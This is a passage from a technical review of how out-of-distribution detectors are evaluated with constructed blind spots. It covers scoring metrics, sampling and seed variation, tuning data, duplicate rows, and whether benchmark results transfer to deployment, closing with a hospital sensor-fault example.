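They used two measures, R² and exact accuracy. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the targets, so a perfect model scores 1 and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. Exact accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct when rounded to the nearest whole number. If the targets have a standard deviation of 10, a model that always predicts 1 too high has an R² of 0.99 but an exact accuracy of 0.

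| TabPFN v2.5, school-level problems | Random test rows | OOD test rows |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| Exact accuracy | 39.5% | 7.8% |

A user who needs a rough forecast might accept the OOD predictions, but one who issues invoices could not. A detector that did not flag those predictions would be right for the first user but wrong for the second, even though both use the same model and get the same predictions. For the invoicing user, about 60% of the predictions on ordinary rows are wrong too, so a detector that flagged only OOD rows would miss many errors.

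TabularMath also distinguishes a model's errors from missing information in the training data. Cheng and colleagues gave PySR, a program that searches for formulas, the same training rows as TabPFN, and it predicted every OOD test row correctly for 72 of the 100 problems. For most of the problems, then, the training data contain enough information to find the answer, provided that the model searches for a short formula. TabPFN predicted every OOD row correctly for only two problems. Increasing the sample from 128 to 2,048 rows raised its exact accuracy by 22.5 points on random test rows but by only 0.4 on OOD rows.

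Disagreement between models would not reliably reveal these errors. Cheng and colleagues tested four kinds of tree ensemble that cannot predict a value above the largest training target. Every retrained copy of such a model would therefore predict too low on nearly all the OOD rows, and the copies could still agree closely.

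## How detectors are scored and compared

After an evaluator decides which inputs a detector should flag, the result still depends on how they train the models, choose the detector's settings and count its alarms, and these choices can change which detector ranks first. With a constructed blind spot, the evaluator can control most of these choices, or vary them and measure the effect.

### The order of an evaluation

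Working in the following order prevents the results from influencing the choices:

1. Fix the blind spot and its difficulty settings. For added features, these are the rule for picking the source features, the values of σ, the numbers of added features and the way of breaking the dependence.
2. Train several models at every setting with different random seeds, and run all the detectors on the same models.
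3. Choose each detector's settings and alarm threshold using ID data that played no part in training and will play none in the test.
4. Score fresh ID and OOD inputs, and compute AUROC and TPR at 5% FPR separately for each model.
5. Plot both measures against each difficulty setting, and show the spread between models.

The simulated-features curves of Madras and colleagues, which also show the standard deviation between seeds, are a good template for the last step. But if a new seed changes both the network's starting weights and the features the recipe picks, the standard deviation combines variation from both. An evaluator could separate the two sources by training five networks on each of five draws of the features.

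An average over settings depends on which settings the evaluator includes. In the Gaussian task with one added feature, the rule-based detector's average AUROC is 0.915 over noise levels (σ) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If the evaluator replaces σ = 0 with σ = 1, where the AUROC is 0.667, the average falls to 0.832.

The threshold in step 3 is an estimate. If the evaluator sets it on 1,000 held-out ID inputs, the false-alarm rate on new inputs will vary around the intended 5% with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Setting the threshold on the test inputs gives exactly 5%, but only because the evaluator used those inputs to choose it.

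### Alarms when OOD inputs are rare

At σ = 0.5, the rule-based detector has an AUROC of 0.795 and catches about 51% of OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. How often an alarm is right also depends on π, the share of a deployed model's inputs that are OOD, which Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, treat as unknown. The precision of the alarms is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

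The following figures are a new calculation for the Gaussian task, not published results. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the precision is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.05), or about 91%. If only 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the detector catches 51 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so the precision falls to about 9%.

A more sensitive detector would not solve this. With the same 1% share of OOD inputs and 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that caught every OOD input would be right in only 17% of its alarms. Raising the threshold helps more, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs. For half of the rule-based detector's alarms to be genuine, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.33%, where it catches only a third of OOD inputs.

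An evaluator can show this by reporting TPR at several false-alarm rates, such as 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and precision at a few plausible values of π. Estimating the lower rates reliably takes many more ID inputs, because a 0.1% rate on 1,000 inputs is a single false alarm.

### Sampling error

An AUROC measured on a finite test set also has sampling error. With n₁ OOD inputs, n₀ ID inputs and an AUROC of A, a common approximation to its standard error is

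SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one random ID input, and Q₂ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random ID inputs. If the scores follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

With 500 in-distribution and 500 out-of-distribution inputs, an AUROC of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.017. The test compares 250,000 pairs, each with one input of each kind, and the standard error would be only 0.001 if the pairs were independent. But each input appears in 500 pairs, so one unusual input affects many comparisons.

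On the CelebA male/hat task, the loss-gradient local ensemble scored 0.684 and MaxProb scored 0.677, but these scores do not show which detector is better. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.007 would have a standard error of about 0.024. The comparison is more precise than that because both detectors scored the same images, but the errors in the two estimates would need a correlation of about 0.98 for the difference to reach the usual 5% significance level. With independent test sets, reaching that level would take about 22,000 images of each kind.

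An evaluator who still has the scores can measure how much the difference between two AUROCs varies by resampling the test images with replacement many times and recomputing both AUROCs on each resample. In a fully synthetic task, they can also generate more test inputs. Generating new replacement values for real rows helps less, because the underlying rows stay the same.

### Seeds and other small details

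Testing on more inputs reduces sampling error but not the variation between trained models, which may be far larger. In an early demonstration, *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) compared seven detectors on small image classifiers, changing one detail of the experiment at a time.

In one test, a ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) served as the OOD images. The ResNet's accuracy barely changed across seeds, at 92.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The table shows how much the results changed for five of the seven detectors.

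| Detector | Average TPR at 5% FPR | Highest minus lowest | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor, version E | 37.7% | 50.0 points | 1st to 4th |
| Mahalanobis distance | 26.3% | 39.8 points | 2nd to 6th |
| MaxProb | 25.5% | 7.5 points | 1st to 5th |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.3% | 46.7 points | 2nd to 7th |
| Local outlier factor, version C | 17.9% | 28.3 points | 1st to 7th |

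The rankings were much more stable when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, with the same two logit-based detectors taking the first two places for every seed. A ranking that is stable on one OOD dataset may therefore not be stable on another.

Szyc and colleagues also measured how much scores varied with the random sample of OOD images. For the nearest-neighbour detector on house numbers, the area under the precision–recall curve had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across samples, compared with 13.3 points across seeds. A confidence interval based only on the test images would therefore have greatly understated the uncertainty about the detector's performance on a newly trained network.

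Data augmentation, the random changes made to training images, had an effect of similar size. A detector based on the logits caught 62% of the house numbers after training with random cropping and padding, but only 4% after training with MixUp, which blends pairs of images. Across the six augmentation settings, four different detectors came first.

The tabular blind-spot benchmarks use networks small enough that an evaluator can train dozens of them. The evaluator can vary the seed, the train-test split, and the layer sizes one at a time, holding everything else constant. Running all the detectors on each network also allows paired comparisons. If one detector beats another by 0.03 on nearly every network, the difference is informative even when both scores vary by 0.10 between networks.

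### The training recipe

Krumpl and colleagues ran a much larger study of how training affects OOD detection. They collected 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes, including various augmentations, contrastive learning, longer training schedules and adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. They tested 21 detectors on each version, using eight OOD datasets grouped into near, far, extreme and synthetic.

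They then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The group an OOD dataset belonged to accounted for 34% of the variation, and the interaction between model and detector accounted for 21%. An interaction means that a recipe helps some detectors and hurts others, so neither a detector ranking nor a model ranking predicts how a particular pair will perform. Without the near-OOD datasets, on which most detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

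Many detectors did best, or nearly so, on the ordinary ResNet-50 on which researchers usually develop them. SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, had the best average rank (5.2 out of 21), but its results varied widely between training recipes. GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations in many layers, ranked slightly worse on average (6.5) but was more consistent. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that researchers should test detectors on models trained in many different ways. Their main study covers only one architecture, although a preliminary check on vision transformers gave similar results.

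More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detecting OOD images. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the ordinary ResNet-50, then fell slightly. Accuracy also affects AUROC more directly, because a detector may score misclassified ID images as likely OOD. Averaged over the models, MaxProb's AUROC was 0.907 when all the ID images were correctly classified and 0.677 when all were misclassified, while GRAM's was 0.897 in both cases.

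A model's overall AUROC is the average of those two figures, weighted by how many ID images it gets right and wrong. With MaxProb's figures, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would have an overall AUROC of 0.884, and one that is right half the time would have 0.792, even though the two have the same AUROC within each group. An evaluator can report the two figures separately.

A synthetic benchmark can also vary difficulty through the training recipe. For example, weight decay can make the members of a trained ensemble agree in a blind spot that the local-ensemble score still flags, as with MNIST's corner pixels. A comparison without weight decay would not show this difference between the two detectors.

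### The data used for tuning

Most detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the cut-off m in a local ensemble. Researchers often choose these settings using a set of OOD examples, which gives the detector information about OOD inputs before the test. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the choice of examples can change the ranking of detectors on OpenOOD, a standard collection of image benchmarks.

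They compared three ways to tune a detector without collecting real OOD images. The first uses images of random noise, and the second uses ID images with small changes that increase the classifier's loss. The third, which they propose, retrains the network without some classes and treats images of those classes as OOD. It chooses the settings that work best on average over several retrainings.

The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD test set. All the detectors except the nearest-neighbour score modify the activations of a late layer and then calculate a score from the logits. PLF has seven settings, VRA three and the others one each.

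| Detector | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered ID images | Tuned on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.765 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.767 |
| ReAct | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.782 |
| PLF | 0.654 | 0.780 | 0.787 |
| VRA | 0.611 | 0.751 | 0.774 |

ASH ranked first when tuned on noise and last when tuned on left-out classes, while PLF rose from fourth to first. The detectors with more settings gained the most from better tuning data, probably because they can fit the quirks of random noise more closely. The effect was smaller for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the nearest-neighbour score won 17 of the 18 comparisons whichever tuning data the researchers used.

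Tuning with left-out classes usually worked about as well as tuning with OpenOOD's own images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using left-out classes instead of OpenOOD's images raised PLF's average AUROC from 0.768 to 0.781 on near-OOD images but lowered it from 0.953 to 0.919 on far-OOD images. OpenOOD's tuning images for ImageNet come from the same source as one of the far-OOD test sets, which may explain part of that drop. The method also requires retraining many times, with 50 different choices of left-out classes for CIFAR-10 alone.

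In a synthetic benchmark, the evaluator can build one blind spot for tuning and another for testing. To choose the local ensemble's m, for example, they could break a dependence between one pair of features, then test the detector on broken dependences between other pairs. The choice of m would still rely on knowing that the blind spots are broken linear relations. Tuning on a gap split and testing on broken dependences would be stricter, and reporting both results would show how much the score depends on knowing the type of blind spot. Choosing m by its AUROC on the test inputs would use information that no user has.

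### The choice of metric

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector that reports standard deviations ten times too small can still have an AUROC of 1. Researchers therefore also use calibration metrics, which compare a model's stated uncertainty with its actual errors. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) found that these metrics often give conflicting results.

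One study trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real regression datasets and 10 synthetic ones, then used each metric to rank the datasets by how well the ensemble scored. Most of the metrics fell into two groups. One group measures the quality of the whole predicted distribution, for example by the log-likelihood. The other measures whether the stated confidence is accurate, for example whether 90% of the targets lie inside the 90% intervals. On the real datasets, some rankings from one group were negatively correlated with rankings from the other.

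The synthetic targets had no noise, so noise could not explain any remaining disagreement. Most of the negative correlations disappeared, but the two groups remained. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) still tended to rank the datasets in the opposite order to most of the other metrics. ENCE bins predictions by their stated standard deviation and measures the relative gap between that value and the typical error in each bin.

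Some disagreement between the metrics is expected because they measure different things. A model's accuracy does not determine whether its uncertainty estimates are correct, so an accurate model can still be overconfident. Several metrics are also in the units of the target, so a ranking of datasets by these metrics partly reflects those units unless the targets share a common scale.

Wibbeke and colleagues tested which metrics were right by generating predictions whose stated uncertainty was exactly correct and then introducing known errors. They ignored changes of less than 3% in a metric. When they reduced every stated standard deviation by 10%, most metrics that evaluate the whole distribution did not detect the error.

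A direct calculation suggests that the 3% limit is partly responsible. One of those metrics is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the predicted distribution and the actual value. For Gaussian predictions, reducing the stated standard deviation by 10% worsens the expected CRPS by 0.26%, far below the limit. The same change raises ENCE from 0 to 0.11 in a large sample.

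In another test, Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every prediction by 0.9, and several metrics improved. They count this as a flaw in those metrics, but the predictions may have improved too. Each original prediction was the true value y plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Multiplying by 0.9 reduces the random error but adds a bias, which changes the expected squared error from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.01y². This is an improvement whenever y is within about 4.4σ of zero.

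The researchers recommend ENCE and one other metric as the most dependable. The shrinking test shows that an evaluator should check how a known change affects the predictions before using that change to judge a metric.

A synthetic benchmark makes such checks easy. In the Gaussian task with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 inputs of each kind, the rule-based detector should have an AUROC of 0.795 with a standard error of about 0.01. A measured value of 0.75 would suggest a mistake in the evaluation. If a detector's score is meant to be a standard deviation, the evaluator can compare it directly with the known posterior in the semi-synthetic tasks of Wizgall and colleagues.

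### Repeated rows

Tabular datasets often contain identical rows, and AUROC counts every copy. Suppose a test set has ten anomalous rows, eight of which are copies of one transaction. If a detector scores that transaction above every normal row and the other two rows below every normal row, its AUROC is 0.8. If the evaluator counts each distinct row once, the AUROC falls to 0.33.

*When Identical Rows Disagree* (Deng, 2026) looked for exact duplicates in all 690 datasets of OddBench, a collection of anomaly-detection tasks. In 355 of them, some rows appeared in both the training and test sets. In 147, identical rows had conflicting labels. In 137, at least one test anomaly was identical to a training row labelled normal.

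Any detector that gives identical inputs the same score must make some mistakes when those inputs have conflicting labels. Deng calculated the highest AUROC such a detector could reach, which was below 0.95 on 17 datasets and below 0.90 on seven.

Deng also tested four common detectors, first counting every row and then counting each distinct row once per label. Average AUROC fell by 0.005 to 0.011, depending on the detector. But AUROC changed by at least 0.05 on 50 to 61 individual datasets, and the top-scoring detector changed on 30. Deng does not treat all duplicates as errors. Five hundred identical rows may be 500 genuine transactions, which should each be counted, or one transaction that someone copied while merging tables.

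Duplicate rows in the training data can also change a detector's score. On 100 datasets, Deng added copies of a few normal rows until the training set was 50% larger, then retrained an isolation forest. Its AUROC typically changed by 0.006, and by 0.076 in the worst case. Training on one copy of each distinct row removes this effect.

The simulated-features benchmark can inherit duplicate rows from its original dataset. If a test row has a duplicate among the reference rows of a nearest-neighbour detector, its distance is zero until the evaluator replaces some of its values to break the dependence. The two rows then differ only in those values, without the ordinary differences in other features that normally hide a small violation, so the detector looks better than it would on data without duplicates.

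An evaluator can prevent this by keeping only one copy of each original row or by placing all copies on the same side of the split. They should do this before adding noise to the new feature, because independent noise makes the copies differ slightly, so a search for exact duplicates would miss them.

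## What a synthetic result says about deployment

A developer who tests a detector on built blind spots usually wants to know whether it will give useful warnings about a deployed model. Getting from the test to that conclusion takes an argument with several premises:

1. The detector finds the built blind spots.
2. The blind spots that the model meets in use resemble the built ones in the ways that affect detection.
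3. Detectors keep their ranking, so the best one on the benchmark is also the best one in use.
4. The alarm threshold keeps its error rates.
5. Therefore the detector will work in use.

The benchmark can establish only the first premise. Which of the others matter depends on the claim. A developer choosing between two detectors needs their ranking to hold in deployment, even if both perform worse there. A developer who promises a hospital that a detector will catch half of all sensor faults needs the synthetic faults to resemble real ones and the threshold to carry over to deployment, but doesn't need the ranking to hold.

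Some of the studies below test OOD detection, mostly on images, but much of the evidence comes from the related problems of predicting a model's accuracy and finding groups of errors.

### Resemblance between built and real blind spots

OOD inputs can differ from the training data in many ways, and a detector that finds one kind of difference may miss another. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Expecting The Unexpected*. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet as the ID data and twelve OOD datasets that cover five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial images, computer-generated images, corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs that each show two ImageNet classes. The table gives the average AUROC of some detectors on a vision transformer.

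| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| DICE, which keeps only the most important final weights | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Combination of eight detectors | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

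The all-layer Mahalanobis distance was the best single detector on adversarial and corrupted images and the worst on photographs containing two classes. Of the five image types, those photographs are the closest to a broken dependence, because each object is familiar and only the combination is unusual. All the detectors were near chance on a control set of similar photographs with one ImageNet class each, so the second object explains most of the effect.

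Combining detectors makes the result depend less on the kind of shift. The method in the last row of the table fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the eight detectors' scores on correctly classified ID images, then flags images with an unusual combination of scores. It rarely came first on any one kind of shift, but it had the highest average AUROC, 0.84 compared with 0.78 for the best single detector.

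SpotCheck, the framework in which Plumb and colleagues mislabelled groups of generated images, provides a more direct comparison because they repeated its experiments on photographs. In its task, which is related to OOD detection but different, a method receives labelled images and has to find groups on which the classifier does badly. A group of generated images counts as found if the method's proposals cover at least 80% of it, counting only proposals in which at least 80% of the images belong to that group. Plumb and colleagues lowered both limits to 50% for photographs from the COCO collection.

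| Method | Share of groups found, generated images | Share found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Every method found far fewer groups in the photographs, despite the easier standard, so Plumb and colleagues warn against treating the rates on generated images as estimates for realistic ones. But in both settings, the methods did worse when a classifier had more error groups, and they generally had more trouble with narrow groups, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as zebras. Plumb and colleagues also had less control over the photographs. The classifiers learned all the intended errors in only 65 of 90 configurations, and they may have had other error groups that nobody planned.

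In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and real shifts on another related task, predicting a model's accuracy on a new dataset without labels. They tested ten prediction methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They called a method effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the true ranking by accuracy.

The clearest comparison applied ten methods to the same 57 CIFAR-10 classifiers on every dataset. Nine methods were effective on CIFAR-10-C, which adds synthetic corruptions to the ordinary test images. Only four were effective on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and STL-10, whose images come from separate collections. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because CINIC-10 has 70,000 images and gave the same result. It could explain part of the drop on the smaller datasets. On 2,000 images,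 the measured accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, enough to reorder similar models.

Whether a shift is synthetic does not fully explain the difference. Only four methods were effective on ImageNet-C, which also uses synthetic corruptions, although Yu and colleagues included only its most severe level. Nine were effective on NICO++, which contains real photographs that differ mainly in their backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shift in NICO++ mostly changes the images and largely preserves the relation between image and label.

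Some of the worst results came from shifts in which an attribute that predicted the label in training no longer does so at test time. In one version of CelebA, most people with blond hair in the training images are women, and the test images show blond men. No method was effective on this shift, and one had a rank correlation of −0.92. Madras and colleagues built the same kind of shift from CelebA with glasses and hats, and confidence scores fell below chance on two of their four tasks. These results are some evidence that a synthetic blind spot can reproduce a real weakness, provided it copies the relation between attribute and label that fails.

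### Why the resemblance is indispensable

Even the cleverest detector needs an assumption about which OOD inputs it will meet, because we can construct an OOD distribution that defeats it. Suppose a detector raises false alarms on 5% of ID inputs. If the OOD distribution is the ID distribution with those inputs removed, the detector detects no OOD inputs. If we keep only the half of the ID inputs with the lowest scores, its AUROC is 0.25. This construction works against every detector, including one that knows the ID distribution exactly, because it uses the detector's own scores.

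Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee performance better than chance without an assumption about which OOD distributions are relevant.

One could object that the OOD distributions in this construction contain only ordinary inputs, which no user would want flagged. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider a more demanding version of the problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They assume the training algorithm sees only ID data. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the best that its class of models can achieve, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of ID and OOD distributions.

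If the allowed pairs of ID and OOD distributions include every possible overlap, detection is not learnable for any model class with more than one way to separate ID from OOD inputs. This is because the same training data are compatible with different OOD distributions that require different detectors, and the algorithm has no way to determine which distribution will occur.

Forbidding overlap between ID and OOD inputs removes the objection about ordinary inputs, but detection can still be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues prove this for model classes that can accept infinitely many inputs as ID and have a finite VC dimension (a limit on how many points they can label in every possible way). They also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs and the model class is rich enough.

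The linear autoencoder in the three-feature example illustrates this limit. It catches the broken input but accepts the distant one, so whether it is a good detector depends on which kind will occur in deployment. The theorems allow a detector to be excellent at catching a specified set of violations, and constructing a blind spot is one way to specify that set.

### Whether the ranking carries over

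The ranking of detectors could stay the same in deployment even if every detector performs worse there. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* for zero-shot detectors, which use a vision-language model such as CLIP without further training. The model computes a similarity ℓ_c between an image and the name of each ID class c. The researchers applied seven detectors to 17 ID datasets. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ID images, every detector missed more than 80% of OOD images on at least one dataset.

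Most of the 17 datasets shared the same pool of OOD images, and images showing one of the ID classes were not removed, so some apparent misses may be correct. The next table avoids this problem by using results from a stricter test, in which each ID dataset has its own standard OOD images. The published miss rates are converted into TPR at 5% FPR.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
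|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 53.8% | 63.9% | 11.3% | 31.0% |
| MCM | 40.0% | 80.6% | 17.6% | 69.2% |
| MaxLogit | 27.3% | 85.5% | 38.5% | 76.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.4% | 81.9% | 62.3% | 99.8% |

The ranking of these four detectors on ImageNet is exactly reversed on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. A developer who chose the best detector on ImageNet would have the worst of the four on the other two datasets.

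Part of the explanation is algebraic. MaxLogit uses the largest similarity, max ℓ_c, which measures how well the image matches its best class. MCM applies a softmax to the similarities before taking the maximum. Adding the same constant to every similarity does not change a softmax, so MCM depends only on the gaps between the best similarity and the others. An image with similarities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 gets the same MCM score as one with 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, but the second gets a lower MaxLogit score, which marks it as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

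The better measure depends on the ID classes. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, an ID image usually has one clear best match. On CUB-200, where every class is a kind of bird, the overall strength of the match separates ID from OOD images almost perfectly. MaxLogit missed 2% of OOD images there, and MCM missed 23%.

NegLabel also compares each image with about 10,000 words that do not name an ID class. It selected nearly the same words for each dataset that De la Jara and colleagues checked. Those words helped on ImageNet but helped little with handwritten digits.

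Which detector does best also depends on the underlying model. In 7 of 13 comparisons of five detectors that need only the class names, the best detector depended on which of three vision-language models was used. BROAD gave a similar result for ordinary classifiers. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the best average of any single detector on a vision transformer but the third-worst on a ResNet-50.

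To remedy poor transfer, De la Jara and colleagues propose a wrapper that makes the choice of detector less important. It converts a detector's score, the strength of the best match and the clarity of the best match into percentiles among ID images, then uses whichever of the three is least typical of ID images. With CLIP, this reduced the gap between the best and worst of the five detectors from 29.9 percentage points to 3.3. But they designed the wrapper on CLIP. When they applied it to MCM on two other models, the average miss rate improved for both, but the miss rate rose on five of ten tasks.

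The accuracy-prediction results include another reversal. One method in ODP-Bench checks whether a model's predictions stay the same when an image changes slightly. It was the weakest of the nine effective methods on CIFAR-10-C but the best of all methods on CINIC-10 and STL-10. However, the same four methods were effective on all the separately collected CIFAR-like datasets, so rankings can be fairly stable between similar shifts.

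Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, provide the best evidence that a ranking of detectors on synthetic images can transfer to other datasets. They trained an image generator to produce pictures that resemble the training images but make the members of an ensemble disagree about the class. Detectors ranked in broadly the same order on these pictures as on four standard OOD datasets for ImageNet. For one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, five detectors ranked in exactly the same order on all five sets.

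| Detector on ViT-B/16 | Generated images | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ensemble | 0.881 | 0.951 | 0.756 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| Energy | 0.842 | 0.920 | 0.700 | 0.960 | 0.979 |
| MaxLogit | 0.821 | 0.903 | 0.681 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| Entropy | 0.806 | 0.892 | 0.632 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| MaxProb | 0.757 | 0.821 | 0.598 | 0.908 | 0.902 |

The generator searches for inputs on which the ensemble's members disagree, which may favour the ensemble detector. But that detector also ranked first on the real images, so this bias cannot explain the whole ranking.

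The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. Mukhoti and colleagues held the ID dataset fixed in each comparison, and all the detectors in the table work from the classifier's outputs. De la Jara and colleagues changed the ID dataset and compared more varied detectors. A developer therefore has the most reason to rely on a synthetic ranking when the benchmark uses the deployed model and that model's ID data. Mukhoti and colleagues also assume that the standard OOD datasets represent the inputs a model receives in use.

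### Whether the threshold carries over

A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate on the benchmark keeps that rate in deployment only if ordinary inputs there resemble those in the benchmark. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where they differ. Each row of a table belongs to an entity, such as a seller or patient, and the deployed model meets entities that were not in its training set. A useful detector should accept a familiar class of product from a new seller and flag a product of an unknown class.

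Wu and colleagues studied OOD detection with tabular foundation models. On six tasks, they compared a random split, in which ID test rows come from familiar entities, with a split in which they come from new ones. The OOD rows were the same in both. All eight detectors had AUROCs 0.052 to 0.158 lower on new entities, and their ranking changed.

A confidence score can fail badly, as it did on a dataset of hand gestures. For known gestures, the median confidence of the model TabPFN was 0.98 on familiar people and 0.51 on new people. For an unknown gesture, it was 0.76. A confidence threshold would therefore flag known gestures from new people before it flagged the unknown gesture.

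Even a smaller difference in scores can have a large effect on false alarms. For nearest-neighbour distance, the probability that a known-class row from a new entity scored higher than one from a familiar entity differed from 50% by about 14 points. If that probability is 64% and both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of rows from familiar entities flags about 13% of rows from new ones.

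Developers can reduce this error without any OOD data. Wu and colleagues remove a group of entities from the training data, score their rows using the remaining data, and repeat this for the other groups. The results show how ordinary rows from new entities score, so a developer can use them to set the threshold. This assumes that future entities come from the same population as past ones, so a hospital that opened a children's ward could not rely on scores from held-out adult patients.

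Their own detector, CCD, uses the same held-out scores to put three distances and the model's confidence on a common scale before combining them. On 14 tables with new entities, it averaged an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.744 for a nearest-neighbour detector tuned on ID data.

### Easier and harder cases in use

Failure on a simple blind spot arguably deserves more weight than success. In a simple test, the evaluator can break an exact relation by a large amount, with few other features to hide the change. A detector that misses this violation is unlikely to find a smaller one in noisier data. Success, however, may depend on a simplification in the test, such as a linear relation.

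But real shifts can also be larger and easier to detect than constructed ones. The simulated-features test breaks only a few relations, while moving a model to another hospital can change many features together. This is why several detectors separated the hospital collections almost perfectly. Similarly, the images of Mukhoti and colleagues were harder for all four of their vision transformers than three of the four standard OOD datasets were. In the SpotCheck results, by contrast, the methods found far fewer error groups in photographs than in generated images.

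A real shift may also do so little damage that failing to detect it hardly matters. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy under shift but did not test detectors. They ran nine models on up to three real datasets. In one, the models predicted whether Americans vote, with training data from outside the South and OOD data from the South. The other two covered lead levels in children's blood, with a shift in household poverty, and the repayment of home loans.

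Performance usually fell under these shifts, but the reported drops in AUROC for the models' own predictions were only 0.003 to 0.060. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model got worse, although their summary by type of training includes some slight improvements. The loan data have only 278 ID test rows, so an AUROC of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.03 if the two classes were equal in size, and a small drop there could be chance.

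These results limit what passing or failing a simple test can show. A detector that misses a single broken relation may still detect a failing monitor that corrupts 40 features. Failing the test rules out a detector when the test is easier than deployment in every relevant respect. For example, a developer who needs to find violations of exact linear relations can reject the pseudo-inverse version of the Mahalanobis distance without knowing anything more about the deployment.

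### Conclusions that need no resemblance

Synthetic tests can help show how a detector works or why it fails, even without the later premises. An evaluator can change one setting, such as the noise in an added feature, and compare the result with a prediction. If the detector's AUROC falls much faster than the value calculated for the rule-based detector, something other than the noise must be limiting performance.

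A test also measures sensitivity to a specific violation, so its result can be stated as a complete claim that another researcher can check, such as "catches 70% of single broken linear relations at σ = 0.2, with 5% false alarms". The claim "detects OOD inputs" is incomplete because it leaves out the assumption that the impossibility results require.

A fixed test can also reveal regressions between versions of a system. If a detector caught 70% of the violations before an update and catches 40% afterwards, the developer has reason to investigate, even if such violations are rare in use. The comparison should include several training seeds, so that the developer does not mistake the effect of a different seed for a regression.

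### A test built from a hospital's own sensors

Developers have better grounds to assume that a synthetic benchmark resembles deployment if they build its blind spot from relations in their own data. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict which patients will deteriorate. The model's inputs include heart rate from an electrocardiogram and pulse rate from a finger clip. The figures in this example are invented, but a hospital could measure its own.

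Heart rate varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, and the two sensors normally differ by random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The pulse rate is therefore the heart rate plus noise whose standard deviation is 3/15 = 0.2 of the heart rate's own. This is the simulated-features construction with σ = 0.2, except that the redundant feature is already in the data and the model needs no special training.

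The hospital could build the test as follows:

1. Hold out whole patients and, if possible, whole wards. Use some of them to set the threshold and the rest for testing.
2. Measure the normal difference between the sensors separately for each ward and type of device.
3. List the faults that technicians have seen, such as a clip that reads too high, a frozen reading or a cable connected to the wrong patient.
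4. Insert each fault into the raw readings of test patients, then recompute every feature that depends on them, such as the hourly mean and maximum.
5. Record how often each detector raises an alarm and how much the model's prediction changes.
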